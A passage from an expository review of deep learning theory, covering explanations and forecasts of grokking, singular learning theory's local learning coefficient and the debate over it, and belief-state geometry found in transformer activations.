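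The researchers had to estimate the critical size because the theory does not give it. The size also varies. Networks that had ungrokked to about 70% accuracy had 800 to 1,000 training pairs, while a semi-grokking run with similar accuracy had about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept, since the starting point and course of training affect which circuits a network finds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures a similar data threshold in networks with only 12,000 parameters and treats Varma and colleagues' theory as the likely explanation.

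A more serious difficulty is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' famous run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would make their account incomplete rather than wrong, but they did not test this.

### Rival explanations and the length of the wait

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking by the overall size of the weights, without referring to circuits. Plotted against weight size, training loss is shaped like an L, high for very small weights and low for all larger ones. Test loss is shaped like a U, low only in the middle. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data at once, but it generalises only after its weights shrink. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated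 it on arithmetic.

Varma and colleagues regard this as compatible with their theory, but think something other than large starting weights delays the general circuit in arithmetic. Delayed generalisation can also occur without competition between algorithms. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method related to kernel regression (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that it occurs in a linear model trained with weight decay and derived bounds on the delay (*To Grok Grokking*, 2026). Delayed generalisation alone is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation.

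The size of the weights can also help to predict how long the wait will be. Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. If nothing else changed the weights, their squared size V would shrink at a rate of about 2ηλ. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, assume that generalisation comes when V falls to a threshold V*, which gives

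delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the squared size of the weights when the network has just memorised the training data. The factor κ corrects for the standard optimiser, AdamW, shrinking the weights more slowly than this simple calculation implies. It was about 0.24 for the one-layer transformers. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a network whose squared size had to shrink to a tenth of V_mem would take about 4,800 steps.

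The researchers estimated κ and V* from runs with one combination of settings, then applied the formula to 26 runs with other settings. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the predictions were off by 17.7% on average. Delays differed by about 20% even between runs with identical settings, so there was little room for more accurate predictions. When the researchers froze the size of the weights or switched off weight decay after memorisation, none of six networks generalised, while all three networks left unchanged did.

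This is the kind of numerical prediction the progress measures lacked, but part of its success did not require the theory. Earlier experiments had shown that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate and to weight decay. A fair baseline would measure the delay once and then apply that rule. The formula also needs a new κ for each architecture. With λ = 0 it implies an infinite delay, which Power and colleagues' run contradicts.

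### Grokking as a phase transition

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) use a physics theory of sudden changes in systems with many parts to study grokking. They compare grokking to what happens when water vapour is compressed. Droplets form at a certain point, and vapour and liquid then coexist until all the vapour has condensed. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the two states are distinct, with no gradual series of states between them.

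In a network, the hidden units correspond to the vapour. Before the transition, each unit's weights vary randomly around a state unrelated to the pattern to be learned. At the transition, a second state, in which the unit specialises in the pattern, becomes as probable as the first. Some units move to the second state while others stay in the first, and eventually all of them specialise.

Rubin and colleagues calculated where this should happen in a network with 1,000 hidden units learning addition modulo 401. Their control variable is σ², the strength of random noise added during training. As the noise decreases, the mixed state should begin at σ² ≈ 0.227 and end at about 0.175, while the typical size of the network's error falls by 30%.

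They compared the theory directly with experiment on a different task, a linear function with a small cubic term added. They trained 200 networks until their statistics stopped changing. At a noise level of about 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic term, and the change was sharper in larger networks. The distribution of the units' weights matched the calculation well, except close to the transition, where finite-size effects are strongest. The networks learned the cubic term from 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would have needed about half a million.

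The theory is less useful for predicting the delayed jump. It describes networks that have finished training, and its transitions occur as the noise, the amount of data or the width changes, not as training proceeds. To make the calculation possible, the researchers also used an approximation that removes the difference between training and test error, although their experiments on finite datasets do show this difference. They suggest that unusual weights could be a sign that a network is about to grok, but they did not test this.

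Real phase transitions become sharper in a regular way as the system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in grokking on modular arithmetic by varying the modulus. Their results strongly favour a transition over a smooth change, but it remains open whether the transition is first-order in the strict sense.

### The tangent kernel during training

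Kernel theory provides another quantity to track, the change in the neural tangent kernel during training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that very wide networks with fixed features do not grok modular tasks, so the kernel at the start of training cannot explain the jump. Researchers can measure how the kernel changes by recomputing it from the current weights at any point as the network learns.

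Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, studied a two-layer network learning addition modulo 29. The leading eigenvectors of the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK) are the patterns of output across the inputs that small changes to the weights can most easily alter. Lin measured how far one group of these eigenvectors overlapped with the sines and cosines of a + b that the trained network uses, where a and b are the numbers being added. The overlap started small and rose smoothly, fastest around training pass 75, just as test accuracy began to climb. A one-layer transformer gave a similar result. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also reports that, in a network learning addition modulo 97, periodic structure in the kernel strengthens after the network has fitted the training data.

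Lin describes the idea as a conjecture motivated by theory, because no theorem covers networks whose features change this much. The overlap also gives little advance warning, because it changes fastest at about the same time as the jump, and a peak in that rate is identifiable only after the rate has started to fall. Computing the overlap requires knowing which features the network will learn. PIRAMID has since found that removing the corresponding directions from the weights damages accuracy far more than removing random ones, which suggests that the network uses them. The group lists an early-warning system for grokking as a future aim.

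### Warnings issued before the outcome

A warning signal is convincing only if it does not also appear in networks that never generalise. Many tests of this have been small. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), for example, tests its signal on five new runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested forecasts more strictly, by fixing the rules in advance and counting false alarms. The study began with 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the wait, and raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. It also passed a test on new runs.

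The forecaster failed when Howe changed the training method so that weight size no longer followed its usual course. A version that combined a measure of what the network had learned with limits on weight size from earlier work on the mechanism still gave 12,400 steps of warning. This is some of the best evidence in the grokking literature that understanding a mechanism helps when conditions change. On modular arithmetic, however, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5%. Some networks that were prevented from generalising showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalised.

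Howe then studied small language models' ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Earlier interpretability research had found that this ability depends on induction heads, parts of a transformer that find the previous occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Before induction heads form, another part of the network learns to attend to the preceding token, and Howe used this as an early sign that the ability would follow.

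In 30 two-layer transformers with different seeds, the ability appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm. Howe fixed a forecast of 825 to 1,125 steps and tested it on new runs. The forecast was right for all ten networks with a wider architecture and less repetitive text, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. A rule based on training loss ranked the original networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. All 30 original networks acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have been off by at most 875 steps, a margin that Howe's forecast narrowed to about 150.

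In a language where attending to the preceding token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten networks that had been prevented from acquiring the ability. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required early signs of the ability itself. The fixed forecast failed when the learning rate or batch size changed, so Howe replaced it with a proportional one, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. The new forecast was right for all five networks in a further test.

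### Larger language models

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking in its original form has little practical relevance, because it mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets and attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. Varma and colleagues' theory suggests why it may be rare outside small problems. Modular addition has one efficient solution that is learned slowly and one inefficient solution that is learned quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably differ widely in learning speed and efficiency, so its overall performance should improve more smoothly.

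Even the definition of delayed generalisation is hard to apply to large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most of these models see each piece of text only about once, and that developers test them on tasks unlike their training. This leaves no clear moment when a model has memorised its training set but cannot yet generalise. Some researchers therefore study looser counterparts, such as the delayed learning of grammar in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026).

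Howe's precursor appears in models that other people trained. In saved checkpoints from three families of public language models, attention to the preceding token developed before the copying ability. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2, for example, had the precursor but not the ability. These checkpoints cannot show whether the forecasts would work for individual runs, because each configuration was trained only once. The method also works only for abilities with known precursors, which excludes most of the abilities a developer would want to be warned about.

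## The local learning coefficient

In their theory of grokking, Varma and colleagues measured the complexity of a solution by the size of its weights. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, measures it by how precisely the weights have to be set. A solution is simple if a large region of nearby settings works almost as well, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) quantifies this. The LLC is attractive for forecasting because Watanabe proved how it determines the error of an idealised learner, but it is unclear how much of this result applies to networks trained by gradient descent.

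### Why counting parameters misleads

Classical statistics measures the complexity of a model by its number of parameters. This works for a straight line, y = ax + b, because any change to a or b gives a different line. In a neural network, many changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged. One example is the rescaling of weights that Laurent Dinh and others used to criticise flatness. Another is any change to the weights into a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Statisticians call models like this singular.

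The amount of redundancy also varies between weight settings of the same network. For example, a unit's incoming weights are irrelevant only while its outgoing weights are zero. A measure of complexity should therefore apply to a particular solution, not just to an architecture.

### Volume and allowed loss

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define such a measure for a solution w* at a local minimum of the loss, averaged over the whole population of data. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller,

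V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the formula also contains a power of ln(1/ε).)

With one parameter and a loss of w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| Allowed extra loss | Range of w, loss w² | Range of w, loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
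| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the allowed loss falls by a factor of 100, the first range shrinks by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of about 3.2. λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time ε halves.

When the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate parameters, their exponents add. With d parameters that each contribute a term like w², λ is d/2, so 2λ is the classical parameter count. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. For example, a linear network that reduces 100 inputs to 10 numbers and then expands them to 100 outputs has 2,000 weights. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible 10 × 10 matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. These changes account for 100 of the 2,000 dimensions and don't affect the loss, so the LLC of a typical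 solution is 950 instead of 1,000.

The LLC does not depend on the constant c. A loss of 100w² gives a valley ten times narrower than w² does, but λ is 1/2 for both. For this reason, no smooth and reversible change of parameters can alter the LLC, so it avoids the problem that rescaling causes for flatness. The disadvantage is that c may matter a great deal when ε is not extremely small.

### Watanabe's two results

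Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, which makes predictions by averaging over all settings of the parameters instead of selecting one. The learner begins with a prior distribution over the settings. After n examples, it weights each setting w in proportion to its prior probability times e^(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. The free energy of a region of settings is minus the natural logarithm of the region's total weight, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

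The first result is that, for large n, the free energy of the region around w* is approximately

nLₙ(w*) + λ ln n

The second term comes from the volume formula. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n keep almost none of their weight. The rest fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ ln n.

The second result is that the learner's average loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/n. This follows from the first result because the learner's loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy from adding that example. Going from n to n + 1 examples increases the second term, λ ln n, by λ ln((n + 1)/n), which is close to λ/n.

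Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network with 1.65 million parameters on 50,000 CIFAR-10 examples. Replacing λ with d/2 for this network gives an excess loss of 16.5. Guessing at random among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the parameter count is the wrong measure for this network. For an excess loss of 0.3, λ would have to be 15,000 instead of 825,000. Singular learning theory allows λ to be that low but does not guarantee it.

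### Trading loss for simplicity

Suppose that a network has two solutions. The simple one has λ = 10, but its loss is 0.01 above the minimum. The complex one has λ = 50 and reaches the minimum. Leaving out the loss they share, their free energies are:

| Training examples | Simple: 0.01n + 10 ln n | Complex: 50 ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 |
| 43,000 | 537 | 533 |
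| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 |

The simple solution is more probable until n reaches about 43,000, where 0.01n equals 40 ln n. Around that point, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 examples.

The solution with the lower free energy does not always generalise better. A learner restricted to the simple solution would have an excess loss of about 0.01 + 10/n, and one restricted to the complex solution would have about 50/n. The complex solution is better beyond about 4,000 examples, but the learner gives the simple one more weight until 43,000. Free energy sums the losses on all the examples, so the complex solution's poor early predictions still raise its total. Even for this ideal learner, a lower LLC does not by itself mean lower error.

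### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating an LLC exactly requires a difficult technique from algebraic geometry. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), mathematicians have exact results for a number of models, including mixture models and some small neural networks. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by shaking the weights and measuring how much the loss rises:

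1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the training loss there.
2. Take a small step that combines the gradient on a random batch of data, a weak pull back towards w*, and random noise.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by n/ln n.

The sampling procedure in steps 2 and 3 is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. With n = 10,000, its noise raises a loss of w² by 0.00046 on average and a loss of w⁴ by half as much. Multiplying these increases by n/ln n, about 1,086, recovers the learning coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4.

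Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. A single matrix could do the same computation, so the networks' parameters are highly redundant. Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks, and the estimates were close to the true values in over 500 randomly generated networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters. They remained accurate when the researchers started from weights found by ordinary training instead of a known perfect solution.

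The step size needs careful tuning. If the steps are too small, the weights do not move far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate can be far too high or the calculation can break down. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks. With the standard method, many runs diverged at step sizes that gave accurate averages. A version that adapts the step size for each parameter worked over a wider range. No theorem explains why any of these methods succeed, because existing convergence proofs make assumptions that the paper shows are false for deep linear networks.

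Estimates can also be wrong for simple models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested two-layer linear networks like the one above, with middle layers of different sizes. A curve fitted to the estimates was 11% to 13% below the theoretical values. For polynomials of degree k, theory gives an LLC of about k/2, but the estimates were lower. The estimator may have treated very slightly curved directions as flat. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval makes some polynomials equivalent. This is less likely, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the restriction should not change the true LLC.

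Estimating the local learning coefficient of a large model takes a lot of compute. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that a single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of public language models, took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### Comparing trained image networks

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next). Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLCs and higher test accuracy. LLCs differed between these networks even though most had reached zero training loss.

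This is evidence that the LLC measures something relevant to generalisation. But the researchers varied one setting at a time, and anyone who knew the setting could have used the usual rules of thumb to rank the networks without estimating an LLC. As with flatness, the setting may also affect the LLC and the test accuracy separately.

The formula λ/n should in principle predict the size of a network's error as well as rank networks, which few complexity measures can do. Predicting the size requires reliable absolute values of λ. Lau and colleagues could not check their estimates for ResNet18 because the true values are unknown, so they recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks.

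### Memorising and generalising

Modular addition is a stronger test because researchers know what a generalising solution looks like. In 2023 experimenters estimated LLCs for networks that had learned modular addition and for networks trained on random tables, which can only be memorised. The LLC grew in proportion to the modulus p for the networks that generalised, and roughly in proportion to p² for those that memorised. Theory had suggested both patterns, because the number of entries to memorise grows as p², whereas the general method needs only a few numbers for each of the p symbols. The estimates for generalising networks were within a factor of two of the theoretical value.

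Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked the LLC throughout training. They trained two-layer networks with hidden units that square their inputs on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak while the networks were memorising, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. The LLC curve closely resembled the loss curve for unseen pairs, although they calculated the LLC from training data alone.

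Cullen and colleagues also estimated a simpler quantity, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, which does not require singular learning theory. It rose and fell with the LLC until the networks had generalised, then began to rise while the LLC continued to fall. The LLC may describe the later simplification of the network better, but it gave no clear advantage in detecting the change that matters for test accuracy.

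Cullen and colleagues used theory to predict how the LLC should depend on problem size. For a typical generalising solution with K hidden units, they derived λ = K(3p − 1)/2. In their experiments, the final LLC grew linearly with both p and K, as predicted. They relied on these trends rather than on absolute LLC values, which depend on the estimator's settings.

Their formulas fit the fall in the LLC during grokking less well. For a network that memorises by adjusting only its output weights, they give a value between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, this is between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the formula for the generalising solution gives about 80,900. The formulas therefore predict that the LLC rises when the network generalises, but the measured LLC fell. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the memorising formula leaves out the hidden weights. Cullen and colleagues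 also note that a trained network may use fewer than K distinct units, but the generalising network would have to use fewer than about 340 of its 1,024 units for the formulas to predict a fall.

### Predicting the change in advance

The close match during grokking was mostly observed afterwards rather than predicted. Cullen and colleagues' theory covers which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and they use experiments to study when the change happens. Networks trained with higher learning rates had lower peak LLCs and shorter delays before generalising, but the researchers describe this link as an interpretation, not a result they derived.

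Lakkapragada tried to explain how long networks take to grok with a formula from chemistry, in which the logarithm of a reaction's duration depends on a difference in energy. Of 500 small networks learning addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship between the time they took and the change in free energy was in the expected direction but weak. In a second type of network, the direction depended on how Lakkapragada identified the sudden changes, so that test was inconclusive. Even a strong relationship could not have been used to forecast the time, because calculating the change in free energy requires the LLC after the network has grokked.

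Researchers have had more success with advance predictions in very simple models. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* notes that theoretically predicted transitions are easiest to confirm in deep linear networks and in toy models of superposition, the storage of several concepts in the same neurons. In larger networks, researchers mostly look for jumps in the LLC and then ask what has changed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the validation of this approach as preliminary and the networks used as relatively small. Jumps may also be harder to find in larger models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, the LLC rose smoothly during training in every Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters.

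### Refined coefficients for attention heads

An LLC for a whole network does not show which part is changing. In 2024, George Wang and others introduced refined LLCs, which apply the same estimator to one component or one type of data. To measure a single attention head, a part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens to draw on, they vary only that head's weights and keep the rest fixed. They can also calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, instead of on the full training data.

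They applied this to a two-layer transformer trained on text. The refined LLCs of different heads changed differently during training, and heads with similar curves tended to have similar functions. The method also helped them find a previously unknown circuit that deals with common sequences of tokens. This shows that the measurement can reveal structure that is not visible in the overall loss, but it is not a prediction of how well the network will do on new data.

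### What the theory explains

The main dispute is whether singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that it does not, because a low LLC need not mean a simple function. He imagines a learner that uses 15 parameters to fit polynomials of degree four. One parameter sets the constant term, the product of two others sets the coefficient of x, the product of another three sets the coefficient of x², and so on. Many polynomials fit training data consisting of the single point (1, 1). Skalse claims that the learner would favour x⁴ over simpler solutions, because its parameters can vary in more ways while still producing x⁴.

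The example does not quite work. The squared error in each of the five coefficients contributes exactly 1/2 to λ, however many parameters are multiplied together to produce that coefficient. The polynomials therefore all have λ = 5/2, and the next term in the free energy favours the constant function over x⁴.

But Skalse's general point is correct, as Lau and colleagues show with a cleaner example. Take a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1,

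f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the model is almost exactly f₂, and the squared error grows as w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. Near w = 1, the model is close to f₁, and the squared error grows as the square of the distance from 1, so the LLC is 1/2. The lookup table has the lower coefficient. Whether low LLCs go with simple functions depends on how the model turns parameters into functions, and the general theorems say nothing about that.

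Lakkapragada found a similar mismatch in practice. When fitted to a sine curve, a wide network that memorised the data had a lower LLC than a small model suited to the task. This means that one cannot rank unrelated models by their LLCs, but it does not contradict the results on grokking, because the two models had different architectures.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the developers of the LLC, largely accepted the criticism. He thought the theory had come close to explaining, under some technical conditions, how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks do so on real data. He agreed that some introductions to the theory had encouraged readers to think otherwise.

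Murfet maintained that the theory still makes the second question more precise. For a single network drawn at random from the Bayesian learner's distribution, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the loss on individual examples varies between the networks. To explain good generalisation, it would then be enough to explain why L₀, λ and ν are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this is a real step, but thought it more promising to study directly how many parameter settings produce each function. He believes that simple functions have exponentially more settings than complicated ones. Both men expected singular learning theory to be more useful for understanding sudden changes during training.

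### Gradient descent and finite data

In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reader suggested that singular learning theory had already explained why large networks generalise. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, replied that the theory covers Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. He added that it shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not that these solutions are good.

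Murfet agreed that the theory does not explain why gradient descent generalises, but he expects the gap to narrow. He thinks the Bayesian probabilities of different regions will turn out to strongly influence where gradient descent tends to go, though he acknowledged that this work remains to be done. Skalse does not consider the gap serious, because he thinks experiments show that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling.

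Grokking is evidence that the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent can matter. Free energy depends on the data and not on training time, so a Bayesian learner that favours the general solution would use that solution immediately. Gradient descent on the same data can stay near the memorising solution for a long time. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which solution is favoured and how training reaches it as separate problems.

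Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, have begun to connect the LLC to generalisation without assuming Bayesian learning. They prove that the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards at a minimum is at most 2λ. They also bound the number of clearly different functions a network can produce near a perfect solution. The logarithm of this number is at most proportional to λ, and the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters. This count can replace the length of the list in generalisation bounds like those described earlier. However, the second result assumes that some setting of the network makes the best possible predictions and that the trained weights are close to it, which is not true of a network that has only memorised its data.

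A second objection, from the researcher Kaarel Hänni, is that Watanabe's formulas become exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity, whereas the puzzle is how networks generalise from limited data. The formula for free energy omits terms that grow more slowly than ln n, including the effect of the constant c. If these terms differed by 100 between the two solutions in the example with λ = 10 and λ = 50, the switch would come at about 31,000 or 54,000 examples, depending on which solution has the larger terms. In a network with millions of parameters, the omitted terms could be much larger. Hänni guesses that networks usually begin to generalise correctly while these terms still outweigh the ones in the formula.

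Murfet replied that this is normal in applied mathematics. Physicists often use approximations that are exact only in a limit, and find out by experiment where the approximations hold. He said Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples in which the theory works with moderate amounts of data. Hänni answered that one can also estimate the omitted terms by calculation, and challenged Murfet to make opposing predictions about their size in large networks.

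Hänni also suspected that estimates of the LLC might not be close to the true value. The results for deep linear networks count against this, but these are the main large networks whose true LLC is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that deep linear networks may lack some kinds of redundancy found in ordinary networks. Even an accurate estimate would not settle the question of the omitted terms, because the LLC leaves out the constant by definition.

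One response is to measure the volume itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates how much of the parameter space around a trained network gives nearly the same behaviour, at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit of zero tolerance. This keeps the constant and allows comparisons between networks in unrelated regions, such as one that generalises well and one that generalises badly. However, rescaling the parameters changes the volume but not the LLC, so the comparison also depends on the chosen measure of distance between networks.

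## Using theory to decide what to look for inside a network

The LLC reduces a whole solution to one number, but interpretability researchers usually want to know what a network represents and which of its parts perform a given computation. They have reasonable tools for checking a specific guess. The simplest is a linear probe, a regression that estimates some quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations. But researchers could probe for endless quantities, so a theory that helped them choose good ones would be useful even if it could not predict a network's error. Researchers have recently used theories of optimal prediction, very wide networks and Bayesian learning for this purpose.

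### What an ideal predictor has to keep track of

If a machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), someone who starts reading partway through does not know where in the cycle it is. The best they can do is keep a probability for each of the three positions and update it after every digit.

At first each position has probability 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 0. The fixed 0 always produces it, the random digit produces it half the time and the fixed 1 never does. The reader has therefore seen the fixed 0 with probability 2/3, in which case the fixed 1 comes next, or the random digit with probability 1/3, in which case the fixed 0 comes next. In general,

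η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where η is the list of current probabilities and η′ the updated list. T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the chance that a machine in the first state prints x and moves to the second.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
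| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After either 10 or 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is certain to be 0 if the history was 01, but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 if it was 10. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same would predict the next digit as well as one that distinguished them, but would predict the digit after that less well.

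Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this machine to introduce a result from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. To predict as well as possible, a system that updates its memory at each step must distinguish any two histories that imply different futures. They conjectured that a transformer must also do this somewhere in its layers. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the process that generates the data determines which points occur. The machine above allows only the seven beliefs in the table, while another three-state process, called Mess3, allows infinitely many, which form a fractal.

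### Finding the fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and calculated the correct belief for every input. They used a linear probe to estimate these beliefs from the 64 activations at each position in the last layer. The plotted estimates formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When they deliberately paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

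They also tried a process that generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between beliefs in the network's activations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched differences in next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information about later digits, although it was trained only to predict the next one. However, no single layer contained the pattern, and the researchers found it by combining the activations of all layers. The theory allowed for this but did not predict where the pattern would be.

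The theory also doesn't imply that a linear probe should work. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that predicts this second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Researchers used theory to decide what pattern to look for, but they learned from experiments that trained networks store it linearly. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time.

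Probably no one would have looked for this fractal without calculating it first. But researchers do not need the theory when the hidden state is obvious. For example, others had already found the positions of the pieces represented inside a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the board is the natural thing to probe for.

### Ten dimensions or 242

Later work by Simplex, a research group that includes Shai, tested the theory more sharply. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. A network could track every combination of hidden states, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take ten dimensions in total, two per process. Covering 95%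 of the variation in the activations should take 135 dimensions with the first method and ten with the second, and it took 11 in the trained network.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking inaccurate because the observer's beliefs about the five processes become linked. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and made better predictions. This is evidence of an inductive bias towards treating the world as separate parts. The researchers had worked out both alternatives exactly, but they predicted the form of the activations and did not forecast errors on new inputs.

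*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) provides the closest link to performance so far. In 16 transformers trained on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, the belief probe's error and the loss on new sequences fell together, both roughly as power laws. This would not help a forecaster much, because measuring the probe's error requires knowing the hidden process, which makes it harder than measuring the loss. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error started to rise again, possibly because a transformer of limited size cannot represent the ideal beliefs exactly and learns something slightly different.

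### Belief states in ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, if there is a single one, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a hidden variable by nudging the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary-looking text. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

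A linear probe of this model recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. But a model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of following the ring reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore reflects recognising the eight directions, which is possible without knowing their order. The model's internal arrangement of the directions was better evidence that it had learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted this arrangement best, and it did not stand out in the comparison models.

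Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without first planting any there. Thirteen groups of features seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of these five was also supported by an experiment that pushed the model towards different corners of the shape. That group seemed to track grammatical person, but it passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one feature should be almost enough. Some groups of randomly chosen features also did fairly well in the pushing experiment. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

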